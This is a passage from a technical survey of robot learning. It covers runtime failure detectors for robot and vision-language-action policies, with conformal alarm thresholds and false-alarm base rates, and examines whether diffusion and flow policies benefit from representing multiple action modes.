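Stopping can also be dangerous. An arm may be holding a pan of hot oil above somebody's hand, a car may be on a railway crossing, and a walking robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over. A planner should therefore treat stopping as an action with its own distribution of costs. UNISafe comes closer to this than KnowNo does, because its fallback policy takes over while a safe action still exists. The timing of a request for help matters for the same reason, since a robot that could still put the pan down at step 5 may already have tipped it by step 8.

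Requests from a fleet are harder to handle if they arrive together. Suppose each of a company's 100 robots asks one question an hour, and each answer takes an operator two minutes. That is 200 minutes of work per hour, so five operators can easily keep up if the questions are spread out. If a power cut or sudden snowfall makes all 100 robots unsure at once, the same five operators need 40 minutes to clear the queue.

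An event like that is also a distribution shift, so the calibrated thresholds are no longer reliable, and some robots that should ask for help will carry on without it. Hiring more operators shortens the queue but doesn't help the robots that fail to ask. Robots that do ask need somewhere safe to wait. A car, for example, might pull over and park before sending its question.

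## Detecting failure while the robot is acting

A robot can start a task well and go wrong halfway through, for example when a cup slips out of its gripper. A runtime failure detector is software that monitors the policy for this while the robot is moving. At each moment *t*, it computes a score *s*ₜ from the policy's inputs, its internal features or its proposed actions, and raises an alarm if

sₜ > δₜ

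where *δ*ₜ is a threshold. The robot can then stop, back away or hand control to a person, provided the alarm comes early enough.

The crudest failure detector is a time limit. If a robot normally folds a towel in 30 seconds and hasn't finished after 60, it has probably failed. A more elaborate detector is worth having only if it raises the alarm sooner. Elapsed time can also make a detector look better in tests than it is. Gu, Ju and colleagues point out in *SAFE* (2025) that only failed attempts in LIBERO run to the time limit, so a score that merely counted elapsed time would separate them perfectly from successes. They therefore cut all attempts at a task to the length of the shortest one before comparing detectors.

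Detectors differ mainly in the data they learn from. Some learn only from successful attempts and treat anything unfamiliar as a sign of failure. This avoids the need to record failures, which can damage the robot and are too varied to list. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) shows a single policy failing in six ways to put a square nut on a peg: it dropped the nut early or late, left it tilted in three different ways, or never picked it up. But unfamiliar scenes are often harmless, so these detectors can raise false alarms. Other detectors also learn from failed attempts, so they can learn which unfamiliar situations lead to failure, but they may miss kinds of failure that their training data lacks.

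### FAIL-Detect: learning what success looks like

Xu and colleagues, most of them at the Toyota Research Institute, call their system FAIL-Detect. It learns only from successes. Its most consistent score, logpZO, comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful attempts into random noise. An observation *O* combines the robot's own state with features from its camera images. During training, the network receives mixtures of an observation and a noise sample *Z*, and learns the direction *Z* − *O* that leads from one to the other. While the robot works, the software applies the network *f* once to each new observation:

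Z_O = O + f(O)

score = ‖Z_O‖²

The network should map a familiar observation close to the centre of the noise distribution and give it a low score. It hasn't learned the right direction for an unfamiliar observation, so it can map that one far from the centre.

Xu and colleagues compared this score with eight others on four simulated tasks and two real ones, in which a robot with two Franka arms folded a towel or wiped up a spill. They also changed the conditions. In simulation, they moved the camera up 10 centimetres during the attempt, as if somebody had bumped it. On the real robot, they crumpled the towel to be folded and put a blue spatula next to it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one.

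Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. A detector that always raises the alarm gets 50%, as does one that never raises it. With the best score for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures slightly overstate what an engineer could expect in practice, because the engineer would have to choose a score in advance.

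STAC, a competing method, samples 256 plans at every step and measures how much they differ from the plans at the previous step. It took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO. On the nut task under familiar conditions, STAC's alarms came after 352 steps, while successful attempts took 151 on average, so a simple time limit would have caught failures sooner. When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a threshold that varied over time, its alarms came after 119 steps.

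### A threshold that moves with the task

Failure scores change even during a successful attempt. Reaching through empty space may look much the same every time, while contact varies a lot. A fixed threshold high enough to allow for normal variation at contact would be too lax during the reach. FAIL-Detect instead uses a threshold that changes over the attempt, which it sets by extending split conformal prediction from single cases to whole attempts.

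The calculation divides the successful calibration attempts into groups A and B. Group A gives the mean score *μ*ₜ at each moment and a typical spread *w*ₜ. For each attempt *j* in group B, the software finds the furthest the score ever rose above the mean, in units of the spread:

Dⱼ = max over t of (sₜ − μₜ) / wₜ

The bandwidth *h* is a value that at least a share 1 − *α* of these maxima stay within, with the usual small conformal correction. The threshold is then

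δₜ = μₜ + h·wₜ

Suppose the score has a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5 during the reach, and a mean of 5 and a spread of 2 during the grasp. If *h* is 3, the threshold is 3.5 during the reach and 11 during the grasp.

If a new successful attempt is exchangeable with the calibration attempts, then

P(an alarm at any point in the attempt) ≤ α

The limit applies to the whole attempt because each *D*ⱼ covers a whole attempt. A separate 5% limit at each of 50 steps would allow at least one false alarm in up to 92% of successful attempts if the steps were independent.

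This guarantee, like the one behind UNISafe's threshold, limits false alarms but not missed failures. A random score would satisfy it and would catch about 5% of failures with *α* at 5%.

The guarantee also stops applying when conditions change. Thresholds set under familiar conditions still worked in simulation after the camera bump, but on the real robot some scores flagged almost every success as a failure once the towel was crumpled or had a new colour. Recalibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but the robot must first succeed several times under those conditions. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of the flagged successes were so slow or jerky that they perhaps ought to count as failures, though an operator would still have to deal with the alarms.

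Small calibration sets also weaken the limit. The real-robot tests used 12 to 23 successes to set the bandwidth, but a 5% limit requires at least 19. With 12, the lowest limit the method can guarantee is 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

### FIPER: an alarm needs two warnings

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system that also learns only from successes. Because policies can often cope with unfamiliar scenes, FIPER raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are scattered.

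To score observations, it uses two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's output on observations from successful attempts. Their outputs stay close on familiar observations and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones, where the second network wasn't trained to match the first. Both networks take the policy's image features as input, so the score reflects changes in those features rather than every change in the raw image.

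For the actions, the software samples a batch of plans from the policy, sorts the gripper positions into bins for each future step, and adds up the entropies of the steps. Variance would be misleading because a policy may have learned several good routes. Suppose five of ten plans pass a mug 10 centimetres to the left of its centre and five pass 10 centimetres to the right. The variance is 100 square centimetres, but the plans fill only two bins, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the ten plans are spread evenly between those two positions, with some going straight through the mug, the variance falls to about 41 square centimetres, but the plans fill ten bins and the entropy rises to 3.3 bits.

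Unfamiliar images and disagreement among a policy's sampled plans can each have a harmless cause. If a stacking robot is given slightly larger blocks, its images will be unfamiliar, but it will probably succeed if its sampled plans all agree on a sensible grasp. In a familiar scene, the plans may differ because the people who recorded the demonstrations worked in different ways. A policy is much more likely to fail when its images are unfamiliar and its plans disagree. FIPER adds up its scores for unfamiliarity and disagreement over a short window, so that a single odd image doesn't set off an alarm.

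Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking them and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones, in which an arm folded a rope into a pretzel and a mobile robot pushed a chair. They caused failures by changing conditions such as block sizes, the rope's starting position and the chair's starting angle. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. FIPER's accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting to 96% for the chair. Used alone, its action score reached 74% and its observation score 67%.

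The table compares FIPER's rule with a rule that raises an alarm when either warning occurs. The "simple" threshold is the level that a chosen share of successful attempts stay below at each step.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both warnings | Simple | 91% | 65% |
| Both warnings | Conformal band | 72% | 84% |
| Either warning | Simple | 100% | 5% |
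| Either warning | Conformal band | 98% | 18% |

FIPER's main result uses the simple threshold, which has no guarantee for a whole attempt. The conformal band had the same balanced accuracy and fewer false alarms, but it missed more failures and raised alarms later, at 47% of the time limit instead of 30%.

The band's guarantee still holds when an alarm requires both warnings. If each warning occurs in at most 5% of successful attempts, both occur in at most 5%, whereas the limit for either one occurring would be 10%. In these tests, however, FIPER with the band flagged 16% of successes, above the limit of between 1% and 10% that Römer and colleagues had set. The tests included changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The proof also requires separate attempts for training the observation score and setting its threshold, but Römer and colleagues used the same ones for both.

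For every method, the window length and threshold type were chosen because they performed best across the test environments, so an engineer who has to choose them before seeing the results may get lower accuracy.

### SAFE: learning from failures at other tasks

A VLA may receive a new instruction at any time, so a failure detector must be able to tell a new task from a failure. SAFE learns from successful and failed attempts at some tasks, and Gu and colleagues test it on other tasks.

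SAFE takes as input the features in the VLA's last layer, just before the model converts them into an action. When Gu and colleagues plotted these features for π0-FAST in simulation, those from failing attempts at different tasks gathered in the same region. In one attempt, the features moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot. SAFE-MLP, one version of the detector, turns the features at each step into a number between 0 and 1 and uses the running total as its score. SAFE-LSTM uses a network with a memory, which can take the order of events into account. Both take less than a millisecond per step.

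Gu and colleagues compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which the calibration studies also use. The curve plots the share of failures that trigger an alarm against the share of successes that do, at every possible threshold. Each attempt is represented by its highest score, because one alarm is enough to stop the robot. The area is the share of failure–success pairs in which the failure has the higher score. If two failures score 9 and 4 and two successes score 6 and 1, this is true of three of the four pairs, so the area is 0.75.

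The table gives the areas for tasks that were not in the detectors' training data. The simulation average covers OpenVLA, π0-FAST and two versions of π0, except for the token scores, which exist only for OpenVLA and π0-FAST. The real robot ran π0-FAST.

| Score | OpenVLA, simulation | Simulation average | Real Franka arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Average token entropy | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
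| Distance to stored features | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

OpenVLA's token scores were close to chance at detecting failure, in line with Zollo and Zemel's finding that such probabilities track the next action rather than the task. The best simple baseline stores features from earlier attempts and measures whether new features are closer to those from failures or successes. SAFE beat it by only 3 to 4 points in simulation. This advantage is uncertain because results for these methods varied with which tasks Gu and colleagues held out, with standard deviations of 5 to 17 points. Because both methods use failure data, comparing them can't show how much that data helped.

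The real-robot result is weaker. Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures at each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. SAFE-MLP's AUROC was 0.87 on tasks seen in training but 0.64 on held-out tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that failures at such varied tasks have less in common. The number of training tasks may also matter. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, retrained SAFE on three LIBERO tasks instead of seven, and its AUROC on the remaining tasks ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across three VLAs.

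SAFE also uses the moving threshold, which Gu and colleagues set using successful attempts at familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, SAFE raised more false alarms than the chosen limit allowed in three of five benchmarks.

### Why most alarms can be false

Test sets often contain many failures, but a robot in commercial use should fail rarely. Suppose it fails in 5% of its attempts, and a detector catches 80% of failures and falsely flags 10% of successes. In 1,000 attempts there are 50 failures, of which the detector catches 40, and 950 successes, of which it flags 95. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are real. In general, if *r* is the failure rate,

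share of alarms that are real = r · caught / [ r · caught + (1 − r) · falsely flagged ]

The table applies this formula to the example, to FIPER's results and to a stricter imaginary detector.

| Detector | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Real alarms if 50% fail | Real alarms if 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 80% | 10% | 89% | 30% |
| FIPER, simple threshold | 91% | 35% | 72% | 12% |
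| FIPER, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 82% | 19% |
| Stricter example | 80% | 1% | 99% | 81% |

In the example, catching every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real failures only from 30% to 34%, while cutting false alarms to 1% of successes would raise it to 81%. Better policies lower this share because they fail less often, which leaves more successes to flag by mistake.

By the same rule used to decide when to ask a person, a 30% chance of failure still justifies stopping if failing is more than about 3.4 times as bad as stopping.

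### Fewer samples and a different rule

FIPER's action score needs a batch of plans at every step, which takes too long with a large VLA. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses the plans that the policy already makes. A VLA typically plans a series of movements, carries out some of them and then plans again, so the unused end of the old plan overlaps with the start of the new one. A large mismatch between the overlapping parts suggests that the policy has no stable plan. The score divides the mismatch by the robot's speed, because a two-centimetre change matters more in slow, precise work. It also smooths the result over time, since an occasional change of plan is normal.

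VLA-FAIL's other score is the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's last-layer features and those of its training data. The two VLAs tested, π0.5 and X-VLA, generate actions from random noise, which changes the features even when the scene stays the same. VLA-FAIL therefore computes the features with one fixed noise sample. Neither score requires recordings of failures, and together they added only 1 to 2% to the policies' planning time.

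The detector raises an alarm if either score is too high, whereas FIPER requires both to be. An either-or rule makes sense when the scores catch different failures. Mismatched plans were a good sign of failure when the robot made fast, jerky movements, while the feature distance tended to do better when the robot kept repeating a failed action. On six real tasks, with about 80 attempts per policy, the combination was nearly always among the three best of the six methods compared. Its drawback is that it accumulates the false alarms of both scores.

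The combination misses failures where the features and the plans both look normal, such as when a robot confidently stops too soon or ignores an instruction. Seligmann and colleagues write that it offers no formal safety guarantee and that nobody should rely on it alone around people.

### Filtering out harmless anomalies

An unfamiliar sight, such as a fly on the table, isn't always a reason for a robot to stop. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents FIDeL, a system that passes each anomaly to a vision-language model before raising an alarm. To detect anomalies, FIDeL stores statistics of how each patch of the camera image looks at each moment of normal demonstrations. It compares a new image with all the stored moments and keeps the closest match, so a robot that is only working slowly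 doesn't look abnormal. The anomaly threshold varies with time and position in the image.

If enough patches exceed their thresholds, the vision-language model receives a description of the task, a normal image, the current image and a map of the suspicious regions. It then classifies the anomaly as harmless or a failure. In the recordings, somebody walking past in the background was harmless, and a spilled cup was a failure.

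Rolland and colleagues tested FIDeL on ten household and industrial tasks, including making coffee and sorting screws. Before filtering, its anomaly score had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for logpZO. They report that the full system improved failure-detection accuracy by about 17% over existing methods. In a soldering example, the filter removed false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures. This trade-off is much more acceptable when failures are rare and minor than when one could injure someone.

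### Finding the moment that matters

Many failures happen within a few seconds, and averaging uncertainty over the whole attempt can hide them. Suppose the token entropy is 0.2 bits for 190 steps and 2 bits for the 10 steps in which a gripper misses a handle. The average is 0.29 bits, which is lower than for a successful attempt that stays at 0.3 bits throughout. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* reports that average token entropy detected OpenVLA's failures on LIBERO-10 with an AUROC of 0.47.

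The method in that paper averages entropy over short windows and keeps the highest average from each attempt. It can give extra weight to moments when a commanded movement reverses direction, a sign of shaking, and to the directions of movement that matter most for the task. A search over about 50 labelled attempts sets the window length and the weights. The full method had the best AUROC in three of the four LIBERO suites. Keeping the single highest entropy value did worse than the plain average, because successful attempts also contain brief, harmless spikes.

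Training labels can also obscure when a failure begins. SAFE's training labels every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, including the moments before anything went wrong. Ma and colleagues reviewed, frame by frame, 500 simulated attempts by each of three VLAs and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task and when, if ever, it recovered.

Such labels are slow to produce, so the detector FailureSpot is designed to need few of them. It first learns from rough labels that software generates from the robot's actions, treating inconsistent plans and unusually large movements as signs of trouble. People then label only the attempts about which the detector is least certain, up to 15% of the attempts at the three training tasks. For individual moments in unseen tasks, the best version of FailureSpot reached an AUROC of 0.91 with π0, compared with 0.77 for the better version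 of SAFE. With π0-FAST, FailureSpot scored 0.86 and SAFE 0.82. With OpenVLA, SAFE scored slightly higher, at 0.68 compared with 0.67.

The rough labels alone gave an AUROC of 0.31 or 0.42 with π0, depending on the network, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same missed grasp, so its plans stay consistent while it fails. OpenVLA more often freezes, and π0-FAST tends to swing the arm about. A score that measures erratic motion can therefore work for one policy but be misleading for another.

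### How much warning, and whether it helps

When FIPER caught a failure, it raised the alarm on average 30% of the way to the time limit. Seligmann and colleagues compare each detector with a time limit alone, counting a missed failure as detected at the limit. On their measure, a value of 1 is no better than the time limit. Averaged over a range of thresholds, VLA-FAIL scored between 0.08 and 0.49 on real tasks, so it gave much earlier warning than a time limit would.

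For safety, though, an alarm has to come before the damage, and it is less clear whether alarms do. Gu and colleagues had people watch recordings of failed attempts and mark when they would have taken over. SAFE-MLP's alarms often came before these marks, and with π0-FAST on LIBERO it predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. An alarm that early probably reflects a task or scene in which the policy often fails, since it can't be a response to a mistake. That would be a good reason for the robot to ask for help before starting.

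Other alarms came during or after the failure. In two examples from SAFE's real-robot tests, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. FAIL-Detect's simulated examples include alarms at the moment a nut slips or a hammer falls. Such alarms can stop the robot from making matters worse, but they come too late to prevent the initial failure.

With its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot's average alarm came before the average start of failure, but many individual alarms could still have come too late. For example, if half the alarms came ten seconds early and half came five seconds late, the average would still be 2.5 seconds early.

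These studies tested whether detectors can recognize failures, not whether acting on their alarms can prevent them. Nobody intervened during SAFE's test attempts, and the FAIL-Detect and FIPER results also compare alarms with the outcomes of attempts. Seligmann et al. and Ma et al. leave intervention to future work. UNISafe prevented failures by changing the robot's actions, but it relies on a world model and a fallback policy, which none of these detectors has.

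Even a good detector may not prevent harm. Ma and colleagues found in their recordings that some robots recover without help, and an alarm would interrupt these recoveries. Stopping after a nut has slipped may avoid a collision, but somebody still has to put the nut on the peg. Researchers could test the detector's effect directly by turning it on for a random half of a robot's attempts, using only a time limit for the rest, and comparing breakages, completed tasks and minutes of human help.

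## Policies that can act in more than one way

A robot that stops because its usual action is failing can finish the job without help only if it has another action to try. Human demonstrations often contain one, since different people do the same task in different ways. For example, half of the demonstrators might steer a robot past an obstacle on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). Roboticists call this multimodality, meaning that one observation has several distinct valid actions, and call each option a mode.

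The oldest way to learn from demonstrations is regression, which trains a network to output the single action with the smallest average squared error. For an output *a*, that error is

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

The error is smallest at *a* = 0, which sends the robot straight into the obstacle. Either correct action has twice the error. If 70% of the demonstrators go right, the minimum moves only to 0.4. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't help, because the average is still the output with the smallest error.

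A policy that can represent both options avoids this blend and leaves the robot an alternative if a trolley blocks the usual side. Experiments clearly show the blending problem, but few have tested how much the alternative helps.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, built four simulated navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 valid routes. Each policy had to output a whole 60-step path from a single image. Policies trained by regression produced paths that ran between the valid routes, and never succeeded on any task. The problem also affects robots that learn from rewards. In a toy task from *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent starts midway between several goals. A policy that describes its action with a single bell curve hardly moves, because movements toward opposite goals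 cancel out.

### Drawing an action instead of averaging

A diffusion policy generates its action from random noise. *CCDP* (2025) describes a training method that adds noise of random strength to a demonstrated action and teaches the network to predict that noise from the noisy action and the robot's recent history. At run time, the policy starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step until an action remains.

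Flow policies, which many recent VLAs use, are a close relative. Training mixes a demonstrated action *a* with a noise sample *z*,

x = t·a + (1 − t)·z

and the network learns the direction *a* − *z* that leads from the noise to the action. At run time, the software starts at *t* = 0 with fresh noise and follows the predicted directions to *t* = 1.

Both networks still train on squared error, so it may seem odd that they don't end up at the average too. In the obstacle example, the average finished action that is consistent with a half-finished action *x* at time *t* has an exact formula:

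E[a | x] = tanh( t·x / (1 − t)² )

For *x* = 0.2, a slight lean to the right, the formula gives 0.06 at *t* = 0.2, which is almost the same useless answer as regression. It gives 0.38 at *t* = 0.5 and 0.999 at *t* = 0.8. Early on, the noise makes it hard to tell which side the action came from, but once the noise has shrunk, even a slight lean almost certainly shows the side. With an exact flow, every positive noise sample ends at +1 and every negative one at −1, so the robot goes each way half the time and never straight ahead.

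Drawing actions at random can make a robot switch back and forth between options. If it chose left or right afresh with equal probability at each of five replanning steps, all five choices would agree only 6% of the time. Policies reduce this problem by generating a chunk of several actions at once. Also, after the robot has moved left, the next image usually makes the policy more likely to stay left. The problem doesn't always disappear, though. In simulated driving, *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) found that a basic diffusion policy could produce both left and right turns but could be inconsistent in complex city navigation when it wasn't given a route.

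Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced Diffusion Policy in 2023, partly to model demonstrations that perform the same task in different ways. It did very well on robot benchmarks, and roboticists widely credited its success to this ability.

### Was multimodality the reason?

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues disputed that explanation in *Much Ado About Noising* (2025). They suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured diffusion and flow policies by pairing them with newer network designs. They therefore trained regression policies using the same networks, with the noise and time inputs set to zero. They compared these with flow policies on 28 benchmarks, including tasks with camera images, three-dimensional point clouds and written instructions.

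Flow policies beat regression by more than 5% on only a few tasks, which demand high precision. One of these is Tool-Hang, which includes a tight insertion. There was no substantial gap on Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, though roboticists often use this task as an example of multimodality. Network design mattered far more than the choice between regression and flow.

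Pan and colleagues then ran three tests of whether multimodality explained the remaining advantage. They first looked for modes in the flow policies' output. They chose observations that should be as ambiguous as possible, such as a Push-T scene where going left or right around the block is equivalent, or the start of a kitchen task with several possible first jobs. For each observation, they drew many actions from the policy. The actions formed a single cloud instead of separate clusters, and in Push-T they all went to one side.

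Another test replaced the policy's randomly sampled action with the average of 64 samples. If the policy had learned two separate routes, the average would often fall between them and fail. The table gives the success rates.

| Task | Noise fixed at zero | One random sample | Average of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Tool-Hang | 78% | 80% | 76% |

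Averaging cost two to four percentage points, far less than it would if the samples lay on opposite sides of an obstacle.

In the remaining test, Pan and colleagues removed variety from the demonstrations by recording new ones from a trained flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, so that each observation had exactly one action. Flow still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, compared with 78% to 58% with the original human demonstrations.

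This last result is less one-sided than the other two. The gap fell from 20 points to 8, so something about the human demonstrations accounts for more than half of it. That could be hidden multimodality, which Pan and colleagues allow for, or pauses and other irregularities that the recorded policy lacks. The test shows that multimodality doesn't explain the whole gap, though it may explain part of it.

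### A two-step policy without a distribution

Their own explanation is that flow policies gain from refining an answer in several steps, provided that training corrects every step and includes some noise. To test this, they built the "minimal iterative policy", which calls one network *π* twice:

a₁ = π(o, 0, 0)

a₂ = π(o, 0.9·a₁, 0.9)

Each call takes the observation *o*, a rough version of the action and a time as inputs. In training, the second call's rough version is the demonstrated action mixed with a little noise, and both calls learn to output the demonstrated action. The policy adds no noise at run time, so it always gives the same action for the same observation. It doesn't learn a distribution over actions.

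It still matched the flow policies across the benchmarks while calling the network twice instead of nine times. The table shows LIBERO success rates after fine-tuning the VLA π0 with each method.

| Method | Object | Goal | Spatial | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 78.0% |
| Flow | 97.4% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 81.6% |
| Two-step policy | 95.8% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 82.2% |

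Neither noise nor a second step was enough by itself. A version with noise but only one step did about as well as regression, and a version with two steps but no noise did worse. All the methods had similar errors on held-out demonstrations, but after a small push off course, the flow and two-step policies gave actions that stayed closer to what an expert might do nearby. Pan and colleagues cannot yet explain why refinement has this effect.

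Regression rarely blends two routes, probably because observations made of camera images and joint positions have so many dimensions that two demonstrations seldom start from nearly the same one. A network can therefore learn to go left from one position and right from another a few millimetres away. In the kitchen simulation, where demonstrators did the jobs in different orders, regression policies produced about as wide a range of orders over 1,000 attempts as flow policies did, so a fleet of robots can behave in many different ways even if each robot has only one action for each observation.

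These experiments cover imitation on standard benchmarks. Pan and colleagues leave open how much multimodality appears when one policy learns many tasks and whether their findings hold for large-scale pre-training.

### Policies that lose a mode in training

The samples in Push-T may have gone to one side because the demonstrations had only one mode there, or because the policy had lost the other. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion policies often lose modes. They started the Push-T block half a turn from its target, so that turning it clockwise or anticlockwise worked equally well, and included each demonstration with its mirror image in every training batch. Even so, ten separately trained policies each turned the block mostly one way, in 97.6% of attempts on average, and eight never turned it the other way in 50 attempts. The dominant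 direction varied between policies, so the task itself didn't favour one.

The cause is the training, not the diffusion formula. When Zhang and colleagues computed the best possible denoising steps directly from the demonstrations, the same procedure produced both directions about equally often. As in the tanh example, a network has to learn a sharp change from "near the average" to "clearly left" or "clearly right". The trained networks learned a response only 5.6% as strong as the exact one, and a small accidental bias then determined the direction of every attempt.

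The proposed remedy changes how training pairs actions with noise. Ordinary training pairs them at random, so the noise contains no information about the direction. The new method matches each action in a batch with a nearby noise sample, so clockwise and anticlockwise actions tend to start from different regions of noise. It needs no mode labels. The table shows the results for tasks with two modes. The last two tasks used a humanoid robot that could work with either arm.

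| Task | Attempts using the preferred mode: ordinary | Matched noise | Task score: ordinary | Matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 98% | 65% | 95% | 95% |
| Stack blocks | 97% | 80% | 97% | 97% |
| Place bread | 96% | 67% | 100% | 98% |
| Fruit to plate (real) | 100% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can to bin (real) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

On two simulated tasks with four modes each, the ordinary policies never used one of the four. Matched noise restored it, but overall success fell from 100% to 93% on one task and from 87% to 73% on the other. In the second task, the restored mode succeeded only 40% of the time. The real-robot differences amount to a few attempts by one trained policy per task, so they are weak evidence on their own. Still, performance did not clearly improve with more modes on any of the seven tasks, and it fell somewhat on most.

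These results fit Pan and colleagues' conclusion, since a policy's success can't come from a mode it has lost. They also suggest that diffusion has a different benefit on data with two real modes, which is that a diffusion policy that loses one mode still carries out the other properly, while regression blends the two.

### How many modes the demonstrations contain

Datres and colleagues define a mode precisely enough that modes can be counted. For an observation *s*, the demonstrated actions must fall into *K*(*s*) sets, called modes, with a gap between every pair. The smallest gap is *Δ*. A wide spread of slightly different grasps counts as one mode if it has no gap. A policy represents a mode if it chooses actions from that set with a probability above a threshold *τ*, such as 10%.

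With this definition, they prove a limit on policies that turn noise into actions. Let *L* be the steepness of the policy, meaning the most that its action can change per unit change in the noise. The number of modes it represents is at most

1 + ⌊ c(τ) · L / Δ ⌋

where *c*(*τ*) depends only on *τ* and the brackets mean rounding down. A smooth policy with a small *L* therefore can't represent many widely separated modes.

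In the obstacle example, noise samples vary continuously, so between those that lead left and those that lead right, there must be samples that lead to every action in between. If *L* is 2, the noise must change by at least 1 to move the action from −1 to +1. With that transition centred on zero, 38% of noise samples fall inside it and send the robot towards the obstacle. If *L* is 20, only 4% do. If *L* is 0.5, the transition is so wide that only 2% of noise samples fall on each side of it, and the policy represents neither mode at the 10% level. Techniques that stabilise training by keeping a network smooth can therefore remove modes or create more bad actions between them.

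The formula is a loose limit, since at *τ* = 10% it rules out a second mode only if *L* is less than about 3% of *Δ*. The navigation tasks show the trade-off more directly. With two or four routes, a flow policy had steep transitions and succeeded in at least 99% of attempts. With 16 routes, its transitions were gentler. It still used all or nearly all of the routes, but about half of the noise samples between one route and another gave invalid paths, and its success rate fell to between 41% and 47%.

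Other policies get their variety from a short random code, which a network decodes into actions. During training, a second network computes the code from the demonstrated action, and a penalty keeps these codes close to a simple random distribution. If the penalty is too strong, the code contains no information about which route the demonstrator took. On the task with four routes, one such policy succeeded 94% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.01 and never with a weight of 0.04. ACT, a widely used policy of this type, has a default weight of 10, which Datres and colleagues expect to leave it with a single mode.

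They also estimated how many modes common robot datasets contain. For 1,000 states from each dataset, they found similar states in other demonstrations, compared the next 10 or 30 actions, and counted the distinct peaks in the estimated distribution. On the navigation tasks, where they knew the true number of modes, the method gave 2.0, 4.0, 16.0 and 15.9.

| Dataset | Modes per state, next 10 actions | Next 30 actions |
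|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Surgical tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

Apart from the surgical task, these datasets contain very little choice at a typical moment, which helps explain why regression does well on them. But an average can hide a few important moments. If one state in 50 had two modes and the rest had one, the average would be 1.02, yet every attempt might pass through a state with two. *MARS Policy* (2026) starts from the idea that the need for several options varies within a task, and keeps them only at ambiguous decision points. The estimates also compare states by the robot's own position rather than by camera images. This could merge real modes or create false ones when the objects differ.

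### Grasping tissue on either side of a tumour

Datres and colleagues designed the surgical task to have two real modes. A robotic instrument had to grasp and move a piece of bowel in a model abdomen without touching a sensitive area, which represented something like a tumour. The instrument could grasp the bowel safely on either side of this area. The training data had 45 demonstrations for each side, and each policy then made 20 attempts.

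The regression policy failed in all 20 attempts, each time going into the sensitive area between the two safe places, as the squared-error calculation predicts. A flow policy used both sides equally often and succeeded 19 times.

One of the random-code policies had lost a mode in training and always went to the same side. It succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts (85%). Three other policies that used both sides succeeded 17, 16 and 13 times. With 20 attempts each, the difference between 19 and 17 successes could easily be due to chance.

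On this evidence, the danger is averaging across modes, and a policy can avoid it by learning one mode well. Engineers might achieve the same result by asking every demonstrator to use the left side. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) also found that, past a certain point, more varied demonstrations made policies worse because the policies chose the wrong mode or blended incompatible ones. Datres and colleagues object that a policy with only one option lacks alternatives the robot may need when an obstacle or a joint limit rules that option out. Their trials left both sides open, so the results don't measure that loss.

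### Telling choice from ignorance

A policy's actions can be scattered because it has learned two good routes, as in the earlier example of the mug, or because it fits its training data poorly. Pan and colleagues trained small networks on the function sin(1/*x*), which has exactly one correct output for each input but oscillates faster and faster as *x* approaches zero. Where the oscillations were too fast for the networks to fit, regression gave the average and the flow model gave scattered outputs. With its noise fixed at zero, the flow model gave the same average as regression. The scatter looked like a range of options, but it came from the network's failure to learn the function.

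Demonstrated actions can also vary because the observations leave out information. A robot's controller is the software that turns a commanded movement into motor forces, and the right command depends on the controller's settings. According to *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026), ordinary observations don't show which controller is active, so demonstrations pooled from several controllers contain conflicting actions for the same observation. A policy might learn these conflicting actions and pick one at random, but only one suits the robot it is running on. The paper's solution is to give the policy details of the controller and a record of the controller's recent behaviour.

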